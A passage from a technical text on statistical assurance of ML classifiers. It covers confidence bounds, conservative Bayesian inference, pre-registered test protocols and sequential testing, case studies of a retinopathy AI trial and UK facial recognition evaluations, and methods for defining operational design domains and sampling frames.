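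Because both estimates are uncertain, Günther and Liggesmeyer replace them with confidence limits, a lower one for the mean and an upper one for the standard deviation, which fail with probabilities γ and η. Writing Φ(ν) for the miss probability at these limits, they get the estimated bound

g = (1 − γ)(1 − η) · Φ(ν) + γ + η − γη,

and choose γ and η to make g as small as possible. The last three terms allow for the chance that one of the limits is wrong. At one step they substitute an observed value for an expected one, and they acknowledge that the bound thereby loses its mathematical guarantee. In simulations with truly normal scores, it was too low only about six times in a million.

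The normality assumption brings little benefit in their examples. In one simulation, the classifier got 6 of 200 instances wrong, and g was 7.3 percent. The exact bound for the same count, which assumes nothing about the scores, is 5.8 percent at 95 percent confidence. In an application to breast cancer data, the classifier missed one of 120 malignant samples. There g was 6.4 percent, and the exact bound is 3.9 percent. The comparison is rough because g has no stated confidence level, but it gives no reason to prefer the normal model at these sample sizes.

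The method failed on the benign samples, whose scores were not normally distributed. The normal model estimated an error rate of 3.0 percent, but the classifier had got 4.5 percent wrong. The consequences are worse when errors are rare, because then they all come from the far tail of the distribution. Suppose that 99 percent of obstacle images have scores centred four standard deviations above the threshold, and that the other 1 percent, taken in fog, have scores centred only one standard deviation above it. A normal curve with the mean and standard deviation of all the scores together gives a miss probability of about 0.007 percent. The true probability is 0.16 percent, more than twenty times as high, and nearly all the misses happen in fog. Günther and Liggesmeyer leave open how close to normal the scores have to be.

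### Updating a prior belief

Engineers usually know something about a classifier before they test it. An earlier version may have done well, or similar detectors may have been running on other lines for years. Bayesian inference expresses this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution for the unknown error probability p, and updates it with the test results. The updated distribution gives the probability that this particular classifier meets its limit.

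A beta prior makes the update simple. Beta(α, β) has a density proportional to p^(α−1) · (1 − p)^(β−1), and after k errors in n independent instances it becomes Beta(α + k, β + n − k). An assessor who considers every value of p equally likely starts with Beta(1, 1). After 3,000 images without an error, she has Beta(1, 3001) and is 95 percent sure that p is below 0.1 percent, which is almost the same as the classical bound.

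Another assessor has seen the previous version perform well and starts with a Beta(1, 2000) prior. He is then 86 percent sure before the test that p is below 0.1 percent, and needs only 995 test images without an error to become 95 percent sure. His prior has replaced 2,000 test images. This is justified only to the extent that the old version's record is relevant to the new one, which the formula does not take into account. The prior also commits him to precise beliefs that he has probably never considered, such as a 1 percent chance that p is below 0.0005 percent.

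### Conservative Bayesian inference

In conservative Bayesian inference, assessors state only the beliefs they can justify. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) gives the example of 90 percent confidence that a classifier's accuracy exceeds 0.999. Infinitely many priors fit that statement. The method finds the one that gives the least confidence in the claim after the test, and reports that confidence.

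If the test produces no errors, the worst prior is easy to find. Suppose the assessor has confidence a that p is at most a target t, and wants to claim that p is at most b, which is larger than t. The worst prior puts all of the probability a exactly at t, the least favourable value for a good classifier. It puts the remaining 1 − a just above b, where a bad classifier has its best chance of passing. After n instances without an error, the confidence in the claim is

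a(1 − t)^n / (a(1 − t)^n + (1 − a)(1 − b)^n).

With a = 0.9, t = 0.01 percent and b = 0.1 percent, the assessor reaches 95 percent confidence after 830 instances. With a = 0.5 he needs 3,270, more than the classical test. The test is shorter only because he starts with 90 percent confidence, and he has to justify that figure with evidence from outside the test, such as the quality of the development process or experience with comparable systems. If he claims no more than he already believed, so that b equals t, his confidence stays at 90 percent however long the test runs, because the worst prior then makes good and bad classifiers practically indistinguishable.

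### When the record omits the type of error

Salako and Muhammad extend the method to classifiers that can fail in two ways. Their example is an autonomous vehicle's monitor, which either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. P is the probability of an unnecessary intervention (a false positive) and Q is the probability of a missed one (a false negative). Both are shares of all decisions, so Q is not the miss rate among dangerous situations. In an invented log of 50,000 decisions under one set of driving conditions, the monitor makes two errors of each type. Salako and Muhammad use the log to show what data their model needs and do not calculate a bound from it. The exact classical method gives upper bounds of 0.018 percent for all errors together and 0.013 percent for each type, each at 95 percent confidence.

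Many real logs would record only a total, such as four failures, without separating false positives from false negatives. Applying the worst prior to this total can give a result that is too optimistic, even though treating all failures alike seems cautious. One prior that fits the assessor's beliefs assumes that a good classifier never produces a false positive. Under that prior, a single false positive in the log means the classifier cannot be good, and the assessor's confidence drops to zero permanently. If the log records only "one failure", the failure could have been a false negative, so the same prior leaves him some confidence.

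To avoid this problem, the assessor can set a lower limit on each probability, on the grounds that no classifier of this kind has ever been free of either error. Salako and Muhammad cite a comparison of 16 pedestrian detectors on six data sets, in which every detector made errors. The table shows the different methods applied to a claimed error rate of 0.1 percent at 95 percent confidence. The conservative rows use the same 90 percent belief in a target of 0.01 percent, with a lower limit of one in a million for each type of error.

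| Method | Instances needed with no error | Instances needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact classical bound | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| Beta(1, 2000) prior | 995 | 2,742 |
| Conservative, type of error unknown | 830 | about 7,000 |
| Conservative, type of error known | 830 | about 8,500 |

A single error cancels the whole reduction in testing that the conservative assessor had gained. Knowing the error's type lengthens the test by about another fifth, but the difference can become enormous when the claim is only slightly weaker than the target. Salako and Muhammad consider an assessor who is 90 percent confident of a failure probability of about 10⁻¹⁰ per decision and reaches 95 percent confidence in a slightly weaker claim after 9 × 10¹¹ decisions without a failure. If the monitor then fails once and he knows the type of failure, he needs about 10¹³ further decisions without a failure to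 regain his confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as the calculation without types gives. These numbers are far beyond any labelled test, and they depend on a floor of 10⁻¹⁵ that no experiment could confirm, so Salako and Muhammad advise assessors to vary the floors and see whether the conclusion changes.

They also offer a remedy for logs that don't record whether each failure was a false positive or a false negative. The confidence calculated from the total number of failures is a weighted average of the confidences for each possible split between the two types, so it can never be lower than the lowest of them. The assessor should therefore calculate the worst-case confidence for every split and use the lowest. Four failures of unknown type have five possible splits, from four false positives to four false negatives. Without justified floors, the worst-case confidence is zero for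 all five, so the log supports no claim.

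## Fixing the experiment before the first test

Every bound so far starts from a count of k errors in n instances. To get that count, the team has to decide what an instance is, what counts as an error and when the test ends. If it makes these decisions after seeing results, it can lower the bound without improving the classifier. It may do so in good faith, since each change usually has a plausible reason. Clinical researchers write these decisions into a dated protocol before the first test, and the same practice suits classifiers.

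### What the protocol fixes

The protocol names one version of the classifier, including its decision threshold. The most obvious way to break this rule is to test ten versions and report the best. If each version has a true error probability just above the limit and their errors are independent, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one passes a test at 95 percent confidence.

Changing the threshold after the test is also wrong, though less obviously. A lower threshold turns some misses into detections but also adds false alarms, so both counts have to come from the same threshold. A team that tries many thresholds on the test images and keeps the one with the fewest errors will underestimate the error rate, because it has partly fitted the threshold to chance features of those images.

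The protocol can fix a rule for choosing the threshold instead of a specific value. Suppose the rule sets the threshold at the lowest score among 2,995 test images with obstacles, so that the test has no misses by construction. The bound of 0.1 percent still holds. The true miss rate exceeds p only if all 2,995 scores lie above the point that cuts off the lowest fraction p of obstacle scores. The probability of that is (1 − p)^2995, the same as for an error-free test with a threshold fixed in advance. The rule doesn't use the images without obstacles, so the bound on false alarms computed from them also holds.

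The target rate and δ also have to be fixed before the first test. One error in 2,995 images gives an upper bound of 0.16 percent at 95 percent confidence, which misses a target of 0.1 percent. At 80 percent confidence, the same result gives a bound of 0.1 percent, which meets the target. A team willing to lower its confidence level to 80 percent after seeing the result would have a one in five chance of passing a classifier whose true error rate is 0.1 percent.

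The unit of analysis is what the testers count as one instance, such as a frame, an encounter with an obstacle, or a patient. If a detector meets 300 obstacles, sees each in ten frames and gets every frame right, counting frames gives a bound on the error rate of 0.1 percent, and counting encounters gives 1 percent. The second bound is the appropriate one if the frames of an encounter are nearly identical. Counting encounters can also make a classifier look better. If it misses 20 frames but never all ten of the same obstacle, a team that switches from frames to encounters after the test can report no errors. The system's task should determine the unit. For a train that brakes on a single detection, the encounter is a reasonable choice.

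Some inputs are unusable because the lens is dirty or the file is damaged. Suppose a detector misses five obstacles in 3,000 images, and all five are among 100 foggy ones. The upper bound on its error rate is 0.35 percent with all the images included. If the team then declares the foggy images unusable, 2,900 images without an error remain and the bound falls to 0.10 percent, but it applies only to railway operation without fog. The protocol therefore has to define "unusable" by criteria that can be checked without knowing the classifier's answer, and specify how unusable inputs count. If the classifier itself rejects an input, that is part of its performance, and the system has to handle the rejection safely.

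The people who assign the labels must not see the classifier's outputs. Otherwise they may be tempted to recheck only the labels that disagree with the classifier, which can remove errors from the count but never add any. For example, if a reviewer re-examines the five missed obstacles and decides that two were shadows, the bound falls from 0.35 to 0.26 percent. The reviewer may be right about both, but nobody has re-examined the images on which the classifier and the label agree.

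### How large a test to plan

The test that allows no errors in 2,995 instances protects the public from a bad classifier but usually rejects a good one. A classifier with a true error probability of 0.05 percent, half the limit of 0.1 percent, passes only 22 percent of the time. The power of a test is the probability that a sufficiently good candidate passes. Allowing some errors in a larger test raises the power without weakening the protection. The table shows the chance of passing under three plans for the same limit.

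| True error probability | 2,995 instances, no errors allowed | 10,511 instances, up to 5 errors | 19,440 instances, up to 12 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.05% | 22% | 57% | 82% |
| 0.02% | 55% | 98% | over 99% |
| 0.01% | 74% | over 99% | over 99% |

The chance of passing depends strongly on the true error probability, so a developer planning the test needs a realistic guess of it, perhaps from validation data separate from the test set. If the guess is 0.05 percent and labelled images are expensive, improving the classifier may be cheaper than collecting 19,440 of them.

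Developers are also most tempted to deviate from the protocol when they use the smallest test. A developer whose classifier fails the test because of a single error can easily believe the error was bad luck, and for a good classifier that may well be true.

### Stopping early

Suppose the developer's team finds one error in the 2,995 images and decides to go on to 4,742, where one error is allowed. A classifier whose error rate is exactly at the limit has a 5 percent chance of passing the first test. It has a further 2.6 percent chance of making exactly one error in the first 2,995 images and none in the next 1,747, which brings its total chance of passing to 7.6 percent. If the team is willing to continue up to five errors, stopping as soon as the bound looks low enough, the total reaches 12.8 percent. If the team could keep adding images indefinitely, the total would reach 100 percent,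 because the observed error rate fluctuates and will eventually be low enough to pass.

Each bound the team calculates during the test would be correct if its sample size had been fixed in advance. The guarantee fails because the team chooses when to calculate. But stopping early to reject a classifier is harmless. In the test that allows five errors, a classifier that makes a sixth has failed, whatever the remaining results would have been.

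One solution is to plan the interim looks and divide δ among them, as with several bounds in one safety case. With two looks at 2.5 percent each, the classifier passes if it makes no errors in the first 3,688 instances, or at most five in the first 11,700 (approximately). The total chance of wrongly passing is at most 5 percent. Dividing δ adds about 1,200 instances if the test runs its full length.

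Sequential tests go further and let the team look after every instance. The classic version, due to Abraham Wald in the 1940s, compares two hypotheses: that the error probability is at the limit b, and that it is at some better value t. After n instances with k errors, the team calculates

R = (t/b)^k · ((1 − t)/(1 − b))^(n − k),

which is how many times more probable this record is under t than under b. Each correct answer raises R slightly and each error lowers it a lot. The team passes the classifier once R reaches 1/δ, which is 20 for 95 percent confidence. If the true error probability is b, the expected value of R after the next instance is always its current value, as in a fair game. A player who starts with one coin and can't go into debt has at most a one in twenty chance of ever holding twenty coins in such a game, however he chooses when to stop. If the true error probability is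 higher than b, the game is unfavourable and the chance is lower still.

For b = 0.1 percent and t = 0.05 percent, the classifier passes after 5,987 instances without an error, twice as many as in the simple zero-error test. Each error adds about 1,386 instances. But a classifier with a true error probability of 0.05 percent will eventually pass, after about 19,500 instances on average, and one with 0.02 percent needs about 8,300. The team may give up whenever the money runs out, since that can only reduce the number of classifiers it passes. It still has to choose t before the test, because the game would no longer be fair if t were fitted to the results.

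### The diabetic retinopathy trial

Diabetic retinopathy damages the retina and can lead to blindness, which early treatment can often prevent. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested IDx-DR, a classifier that examines photographs of the retina and decides without a doctor whether a patient should see an eye specialist. The paper expresses the classifier's two error rates in terms of sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the system flags, so the false negative rate is one minus the sensitivity. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it clears.

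The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary-care practices in the United States in 2017. The practices' own staff took the photographs. None had photographed eyes before, and each had four hours of training. Expert photographers then took better pictures of the same eyes, covering a wider area and including stereo views and cross-sectional scans. Three readers at a specialised centre graded the stereo photographs by majority vote without seeing the system's output. Each patient was one unit of analysis, labelled according to the worse eye.

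IDx, the manufacturer, funded the trial and so had a reason to want a good result. A separate contractor locked the system and its threshold before the trial began, held the results, and kept them from IDx until the database was final. There were no interim analyses. The protocol did allow the statistician to recruit more people with high blood sugar if too few diseased participants enrolled, and the statistician did so without seeing the system's outputs. Samples enriched this way need a correction, which the protocol also specified.

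The sample size shows how modest the claim was. Abràmoff and colleagues planned for 149 participants with the disease and 682 without, to test whether sensitivity exceeded 75 percent and specificity exceeded 77.5 percent, each at 97.5 percent confidence. The trial could succeed only if both tests did, so they did not need to divide δ between the tests. They calculated the sample size assuming a true sensitivity of 85 percent and a true specificity of 82.5 percent, with at least 85 percent power.

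The system flagged 173 of the 198 diseased participants whose results could be analyzed. From this, the planned statistical model estimated sensitivity at 87.2 percent (95 percent interval 81.8 to 91.2). Specificity was 90.7 percent (88.3 to 92.7). The paper's summary states that the system exceeded endpoints of 85 percent for sensitivity and 82.5 percent for specificity. The whole specificity interval is above its endpoint, but the sensitivity interval extends more than three points below 85 percent. The trial showed that the system misses fewer than 25 percent of cases, and probably fewer than 19 percent. If a system's true sensitivity were 87 percent, a trial with the same power would need about 2,700 diseased participants to show that it exceeds 85 percent.

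Of the 892 people who completed the procedures, 73 are missing from these figures. Forty had no complete grading from the reading centre. Abràmoff and colleagues recalculated the results as if the system had been wrong about all of them, which lowered sensitivity to 80.7 percent and specificity to 89.8 percent, both above the values the trial had to beat. For the other 33, the system rejected the photographs as too poor, even after repeated attempts and drops to widen the pupils. Ten of these patients had the disease. Counting them as misses would give a sensitivity of 173 out of 208, or 83 percent. That is too severe, because the system didn't clear them, but it shows how much the rule for unusable inputs can affect the result. People with cloudy lenses made up nearly half of the excluded group and a tenth of the rest.

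An almost identical system had reached 97 percent sensitivity on a laboratory data set, so the miss rate in the practices was about four times as high. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the difference to the staff's poorer photographs, a less selected group of patients and stricter labels. In the laboratory, experts had graded the same images that the system analyzed, so a swelling invisible in those images could not count as a miss.

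The result supports using the system in a primary-care practice on adults with diabetes but no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, with the same camera and operator training as in the trial. The trial excluded people with persistent vision loss or previous laser treatment of the retina, so it gives no error rate for them. In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the system for people aged 22 or older without a previous diagnosis, a group that closely matches the trial's participants.

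Most evidence from later use does not measure how many cases the system misses. For example, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the manufacturer reports installations in more than 1,000 clinics, and *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* concerns how many patients a clinic can treat. To measure missed cases in routine use, someone would have to take expert photographs of patients whom the system has cleared.

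*Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a new trial that the manufacturer ran when it wanted to use a cheaper handheld camera. The new camera takes one image per eye instead of two, with less contrast and a smaller view of the retina, so the old error rates do not apply. Enrolment at eight practices began on 3 March 2023, and the public registration of the protocol and endpoints is dated 29 March. Nothing suggests that anyone looked at results in those 26 days, but the registration can only prove that the team had decided on the protocol and endpoints by 29 March.

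### Face recognition on British streets

Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people and alerts an officer when a similarity score exceeds a threshold. A false alert can lead the police to stop an innocent person, and a miss lets a wanted person pass undetected. The identities of ordinary passers-by are unknown, so the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, supplied people whose identities it knew. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, describes how 405 volunteers, most of them from agencies for film extras, joined the crowd at five police deployments in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022. They walked past the cameras about 4,000 times, and a barcode scan logged each pass. The police recorded the video, and the laboratory later replayed it through NEC's facial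 recognition software.

The replay allowed two experiments with the same walks. One measured how often the software missed volunteers whose photographs had been added to a watchlist of about 178,000 police images. The other left their photographs out, so any alert on a volunteer was false. Both experiments counted each walk through the cameras' field of view once, however many frames it took. At NEC's default threshold of 0.6, the software recognised 89 percent of the volunteers on the list and raised a false alert on 0.30 percent of walks.

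Mansfield did not fix the settings behind these figures in advance. His first settings gave an overall recognition rate of 85 percent on the London videos. He then relaxed the software's criteria for detecting a face, which raised the recognition rate to 89 percent and the false alert rate from 0.25 to 0.30 percent. He reports both sets of results, which is the right way to handle a late change, but his main result, 89 percent, comes from settings adjusted on the same videos. With a single adjustment and 4,000 walks, the bias is probably small.

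He calculated his headline false alert rate, one in 6,000 for a watchlist of 10,000 faces, by dividing the observed 0.30 percent by 17.8, the ratio of the two list sizes. This would be exact if each false alert came from a single resemblance, but some people resemble several others. One volunteer's photographs scored above 0.6 against five people in the database. A shorter list reduces false alerts for such a person by less than the division implies, so the calculated rate may be too low.

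The National Physical Laboratory has since used the same 2022 material to test other software. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) covers the Cognitec algorithm that searches the Police National Database for matches to a still photograph. The algorithm ranked the correct person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. In one of the other three, it could not process the photograph, and the laboratory counted this as a failure instead of dropping it. In searches for people not in the database, with a threshold of 0.8, the algorithm returned a false match for 9.9 percent of photographs of Black women, 0.4 percent for Black men and 0.04 percent for White people. At 0.9 there were no false matches, but the recognition rate fell to 91.9 percent. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) also tested an Idemia algorithm intended for a new national matching service.

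The newest test, the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), replays the street videos through the software that Essex Police use. The table gives its results for a watchlist of 180,000 and shows false alerts as a share of walks.

| Threshold | Recognised | False alerts, all | False alerts, Black women | False alerts, White volunteers | People with a false alert |
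|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 1.20% | 5.02% | 0.12% | 27 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 0.52% | 2.67% | 0% | 10 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 0.17% | 0.83% | 0% | 3 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 0.05% | 0.33% | 0% | 1 |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The last column shows why the unit matters. At threshold 55 there were seven false alerts, and the group rates imply that one woman caused five of them. The National Physical Laboratory therefore calculated a rate for each person and then averaged those rates. This gives a standard error of 0.13 percentage points for the overall rate, about twice what treating the walks as independent would have given.

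The laboratory considers the software equitable at threshold 55 because the differences between groups are not statistically significant there. This criterion puts the burden of proof in the wrong place, since software counts as equitable until the data show a difference, and a smaller test is easier to pass. With three affected people, hardly any difference could be significant. In the retinopathy trial, by contrast, the system counted as inadequate until the data showed otherwise, so a small trial would probably have failed. Even at a threshold where none of the 60 Black women tested set off a false alert, the result is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with up to 4.9 percent of Black women setting one off in ten walks past a list of this size. At threshold 50 the difference was significant, and the laboratory judged the software inequitable for a watchlist of 18,000 because the calculated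 rate for Black women exceeded the maximum of one in 1,000 suggested by police guidance.

Essex Police's experience shows that a recognition rate means little outside its test conditions. According to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*, campaigners pointed out that the force had first intended to use a threshold of "0.6 or above", a figure from the test of NEC's software. Corsight's scores use a different scale. In 2025, University of Cambridge researchers tested the Corsight system on actors walking past police vans in Chelmsford. There were 188 actors, according to Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. At threshold 55, the system recognised 50.7 percent of those on the watchlist, compared with 89 percent in the laboratory at the same threshold.

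The two tests used different cameras and streets, and may have used different versions of the software. Essex Police (2026) note that both found an effect of environmental conditions. The 2022 material was also favourable because all five days were bright, the volunteers were told not to look down at their phones, and their watchlist photographs were at most a day or two old, whereas a wanted person's may be years old. The 89 percent figure is fair for comparing algorithms on the same recordings, but it was far too high as a forecast for a van in Chelmsford. The Cambridge figure applies to that van's set-up, not to the software in general.

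The Cambridge test also found that the system recognised Black participants significantly more often than others, and Essex then paused its deployments. In the laboratory's results, the system also recognised Black men more often than White men, at 94 percent against 86 percent, but the difference was not significant. According to Biometric Update, the force took the second study to suggest no statistically relevant bias. However, an eight-point difference that might be due to chance is weak evidence that the two rates are equal.

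Routine operation can supply much larger samples, but only for estimating the false alert rate. Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that police on London's railways scanned more than 500,000 faces, with one false match and no arrests resulting directly from the system. If every scan were independent, the upper bound on the false alert rate would be about one in 105,000 at 95 percent confidence, although many commuters presumably passed the cameras more than once. Officers can check whether an alert was false, but nobody knows how many people on the watchlist passed without triggering one, so the scans give no bound on the miss rate.

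## Which inputs belong to the application context

A bound on an error rate applies to the mix of inputs that the testers sampled. If the testers want the bound to hold for a particular railway line or city, they need to know which inputs occur there and how often. The table describes an invented classifier in a car that encounters only three situations.

| Situation | Share of inputs | Error rate | Contribution to the overall rate |
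|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 90% | 0.1% | 0.090% |
| Rain by day | 9% | 0.5% | 0.045% |
| Rain at night | 1% | 5% | 0.050% |
| All inputs | 100% | | 0.185% |

Rain at night makes up 1 percent of the inputs but causes 27 percent of the errors. Testers who collect the same number of images in each situation and count the errors will find an error rate of about 1.87 percent, ten times the true rate. They can correct this by weighting each situation's error rate by its share of the inputs. Testers who collect images only on clear days will find about 0.1 percent, little more than half the true rate, and they can't correct this by weighting because they have no images of rain. Collecting more clear-day images makes this worse, because the upper bound on the error rate moves closer to 0.1 percent and eventually drops below the true rate.

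### Allowed, frequent and familiar inputs

Engineers use several terms for the inputs that belong to an application, and often confuse these terms. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which a system is allowed to operate. It gives permitted ranges for parameters such as speed or time of day. According to *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster et al., 2026), the ODD must also describe how the parameters depend on one another, for example how an aircraft's landing speed depends on the weather.

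The operational profile describes how often each input occurs. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a probability density over all possible inputs. Kaindl and Kramer use "applicability domain" for the range of inputs within which a model interpolates between its training instances.

These three can differ. For example, the ODD of the railway obstacle detector might cover one freight line by day and night but exclude snow, while the training images might come from several lines and include snow.

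| Image | Allowed (ODD) | Occurs in use (operational profile) | Close to the training data (applicability domain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camel on the track in sunshine | Yes | Practically never | No |
| Fallen tree in a sudden snow shower | No | Most winters | Yes |
| Parked wagon under a freight yard's new orange lamps | Yes | Every night | No |
| Fallen tree on a neighbouring line in sunshine | No | Never, if trains keep to their line | Yes |

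Representativeness has no column because it is a relation between a sample and a population, so no single image can have it. Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024), in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, consider a data set representative if it contains instances of each situation in proportion to that situation's probability. An image of a fallen tree in sunshine on the approved line is allowed, plausible and familiar, but 3,000 such images do not represent a year on the line. A random sample of everything the cameras recorded last year represents that year, though it may well include snow showers that the ODD forbids.

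Pai treats a careful description of the input distribution as part of defining the ODD, and Wiesbrock and Großmann call their distribution a probability model of the ODD. Either usage is harmless as long as engineers write down both the limits of the ODD and how often conditions occur within it, because a list of permitted conditions alone does not determine an error rate. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) points out that autonomous vehicles need probabilities within the ODD as well as a list of scenarios. It also cites a language model that scored 90.9 percent on one set of reading questions and 55.2 percent on another. The model's overall score could be anywhere between the two, depending on the mix of questions.

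Testers may restrict the operational profile to the ODD only if something reliably stops the system from operating outside it. If a train needs ten minutes to reach a place where it can wait out a snow shower, the detector operates in snow for those ten minutes, and the safety case has to account for them.

### Building a sampling frame

A sampling frame is the list from which a survey draws its sample, such as a register of addresses. No register of future camera images exists, so testers have to build a frame from situations and how often each occurs.

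Wiesbrock and Großmann begin with the conditions that affect errors. They use an ontology, a structured vocabulary of the things that can occur in the operational design domain (ODD) and their properties. Choosing one value for each property gives a situation, for example a teenager between 0.80 and 1.65 metres tall. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 situations, and twenty give more than a million.

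Their rule is to keep refining the situations until every instance within a situation has the same probability of causing a failure. They adapted it from the testing of conventional systems such as brakes, where testers may assume that any speed between 30 and 80 km/h leads to the same result. The rule is stricter than necessary for estimating an overall error rate. If testers draw instances at random within a situation, the error rate they measure for it is unbiased even when some instances are harder than others. Uniform difficulty matters when testers use whatever images they have, for example if all their rainy-night images come from well-lit streets.

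The frequencies should come from field records where possible. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), a paper on systems of several language models, estimates each situation's share from a usage log and uses an interval for that share in the final reliability claim. The exact binomial bound also works for these shares. If 10 of 1,000 independently logged inputs in the driving example show rain at night, the true share could be as high as 1.7 percent at 95 percent confidence. If the extra rainy nights replaced clear days, the overall error rate would be 0.22 percent instead of 0.185 percent. This bound can also be too low, so the testers have to allocate part of δ to it.

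Field records also have gaps. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* lists three causes: scarce records for some important kinds of task, privacy limits, and selective feedback. Similarly, if a car fleet saves images only after hard braking, near-collisions will be overrepresented in its records. The records must also measure the right quantity. A weather service can supply the hours of rain per year, but estimating a miss rate requires the share of obstacles that appear in rain, which may be quite different.

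Where no log covers a combination of conditions, Wiesbrock and Großmann start from published statistics on single properties and then model the dependencies between them, such as how height depends on age. Multiplying the separate shares can give a very inaccurate estimate. If 2 percent of inputs show fog and 10 percent come from dawn or dusk, multiplication gives 0.2 percent for fog at dawn or dusk. But if half of all fog occurs at those hours, the true share is 1 percent.

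They tried this on a network that recognises attributes of pedestrians. The developer's data gave an accuracy of about 95.5 percent, while test sets that covered all combinations evenly gave a clearly different figure. Matching the frequencies of single attributes brought the result closer to the developer's, and modelling the dependencies brought it closer still. This supports modelling dependencies, but it does not show that the frame matches a real street, because the test images came from the training data and the results were judged against the developer's own figure.

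A second experiment concerned combinatorial testing, in which testers cover every pair, triple or quadruple of conditions with as few cases as possible. The more conditions Wiesbrock and Großmann combined, the less the test images reflected the distribution of the data. Such a test set can cover every combination without being representative. It may reveal a combination that the classifier cannot handle, but its raw error count is a poor estimate of how often errors will occur.

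Systematic combination has the advantage of producing situations that no record contains. Experts must judge how often these situations occur, and testers must stage or simulate them. In a German railway project, Wiesbrock and Großmann sample situations from such a frame and render them in a three-dimensional simulation, where the correct labels are known from the start. The classifier's error rate on rendered images may differ from its rate on real ones.

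### Letting the data define the domain

Experts usually write the ODD early in development, when they may not yet know how weather, speed and other parameters interact. Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, derive it afterwards from recorded data. In their method each recorded condition x_i is a point whose coordinates are parameters such as altitude and speed. Around it they place a bell-shaped function α_i(x), which equals 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance. They combine these functions as

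α(x) = 1 − Π (1 − α_i(x)),

so that α(x) is close to 1 near recorded points and close to 0 far away from all of them. A condition x belongs to the domain if α(x) is at least ζ. They set this threshold with held-out records, so that at most a chosen share of future conditions of the same kind, say 10 percent, falls outside. If experts supply points that must lie outside, the algorithm narrows the most influential bells until α is low enough there. Before any of this, Christensen and colleagues remove repeated records, so a condition that occurred a thousand times counts the same as one that occurred once. The result is therefore a domain and contains no operational profile.

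They tested the method on two prototype collision-avoidance systems for aircraft, one vertical (622,110 recorded states) and one horizontal (385,925). The true domain was known in both cases, and more than 99 percent of the validation points that the method accepted were inside it. But with the threshold set to exclude 10 percent, the method accepted only 59 percent of the permitted points for the vertical system and 46 percent for the horizontal one. The 10 percent limit applies to conditions that resemble the records. Half of the validation points, however, were drawn evenly from the whole parameter range and a little beyond, including large regions that no recorded flight had visited.

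The method handles gaps inside the domain well. Christensen and colleagues cut a forbidden region out of the vertical data. The convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that encloses all recorded points, wrongly accepted 55 percent of test points from that region. Their method accepted 4.2 percent, and 0.55 percent once they supplied the forbidden points. The method was much less reliable in a sparse five-dimensional example. At a fixed threshold, the derived and true domains overlapped by at most 3 percent with the default rule for the width of the bells, and by up to 59 percent with another setting.

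Christensen and colleagues acknowledge the main objection, which is that dense data show where a system has operated, and this may not be where it operates safely. The domain therefore includes dangerous conditions that were recorded and excludes harmless ones that were not. They did not examine what happens if conditions change between development and use, or if some records are mislabelled.

If the same records define the domain and supply the test instances, the test covers the domain by construction and cannot reveal conditions missing from it. If a car's records contain no floods, its domain will exclude them, but the car can still drive into one. Excluding unrecorded conditions makes the car safer only if it can recognise them and stop. Christensen and colleagues sensibly present the derived domain as one piece of evidence alongside expert judgement. Kaakai and Adibhatla (2023), in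 *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, also work from data but leave the choice of parameters to engineers, who sort the data a model can encounter by their effect on the aircraft system.

### CUBICS

The weighted sum in the driving example can also serve as a running assessment of a classifier in use. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the ODD into situations by conditions such as weather and time of day. For each situation they count the correct results r and the failures s, and estimate the probability of a correct result as

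(r + 1) / (r + s + 2).

This is the Bayesian estimate for an assessor who initially considers every probability equally likely. They also calculate an uncertainty, 2/(r + s + 2), which falls from 1 towards 0 as evidence accumulates. To get an overall figure, they weight each situation's estimate by how often the situation occurs. When the system cannot determine its situation, they split the evidence among the possible situations by probability. If rain is 80 percent likely, a failure adds 0.8 to the failures in rain and 0.2 to those in dry weather.

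Herd and colleagues ran a simulation with eight situations and 5,000 operating cycles. The estimates approached the failure rates they had set, though estimates for rare situations remained more uncertain. They then trained the object detector YOLOv12 on BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 annotated driving images, and evaluated it on the 10,000 validation images. The table shows its recall for people, the share of labelled people it found.

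| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

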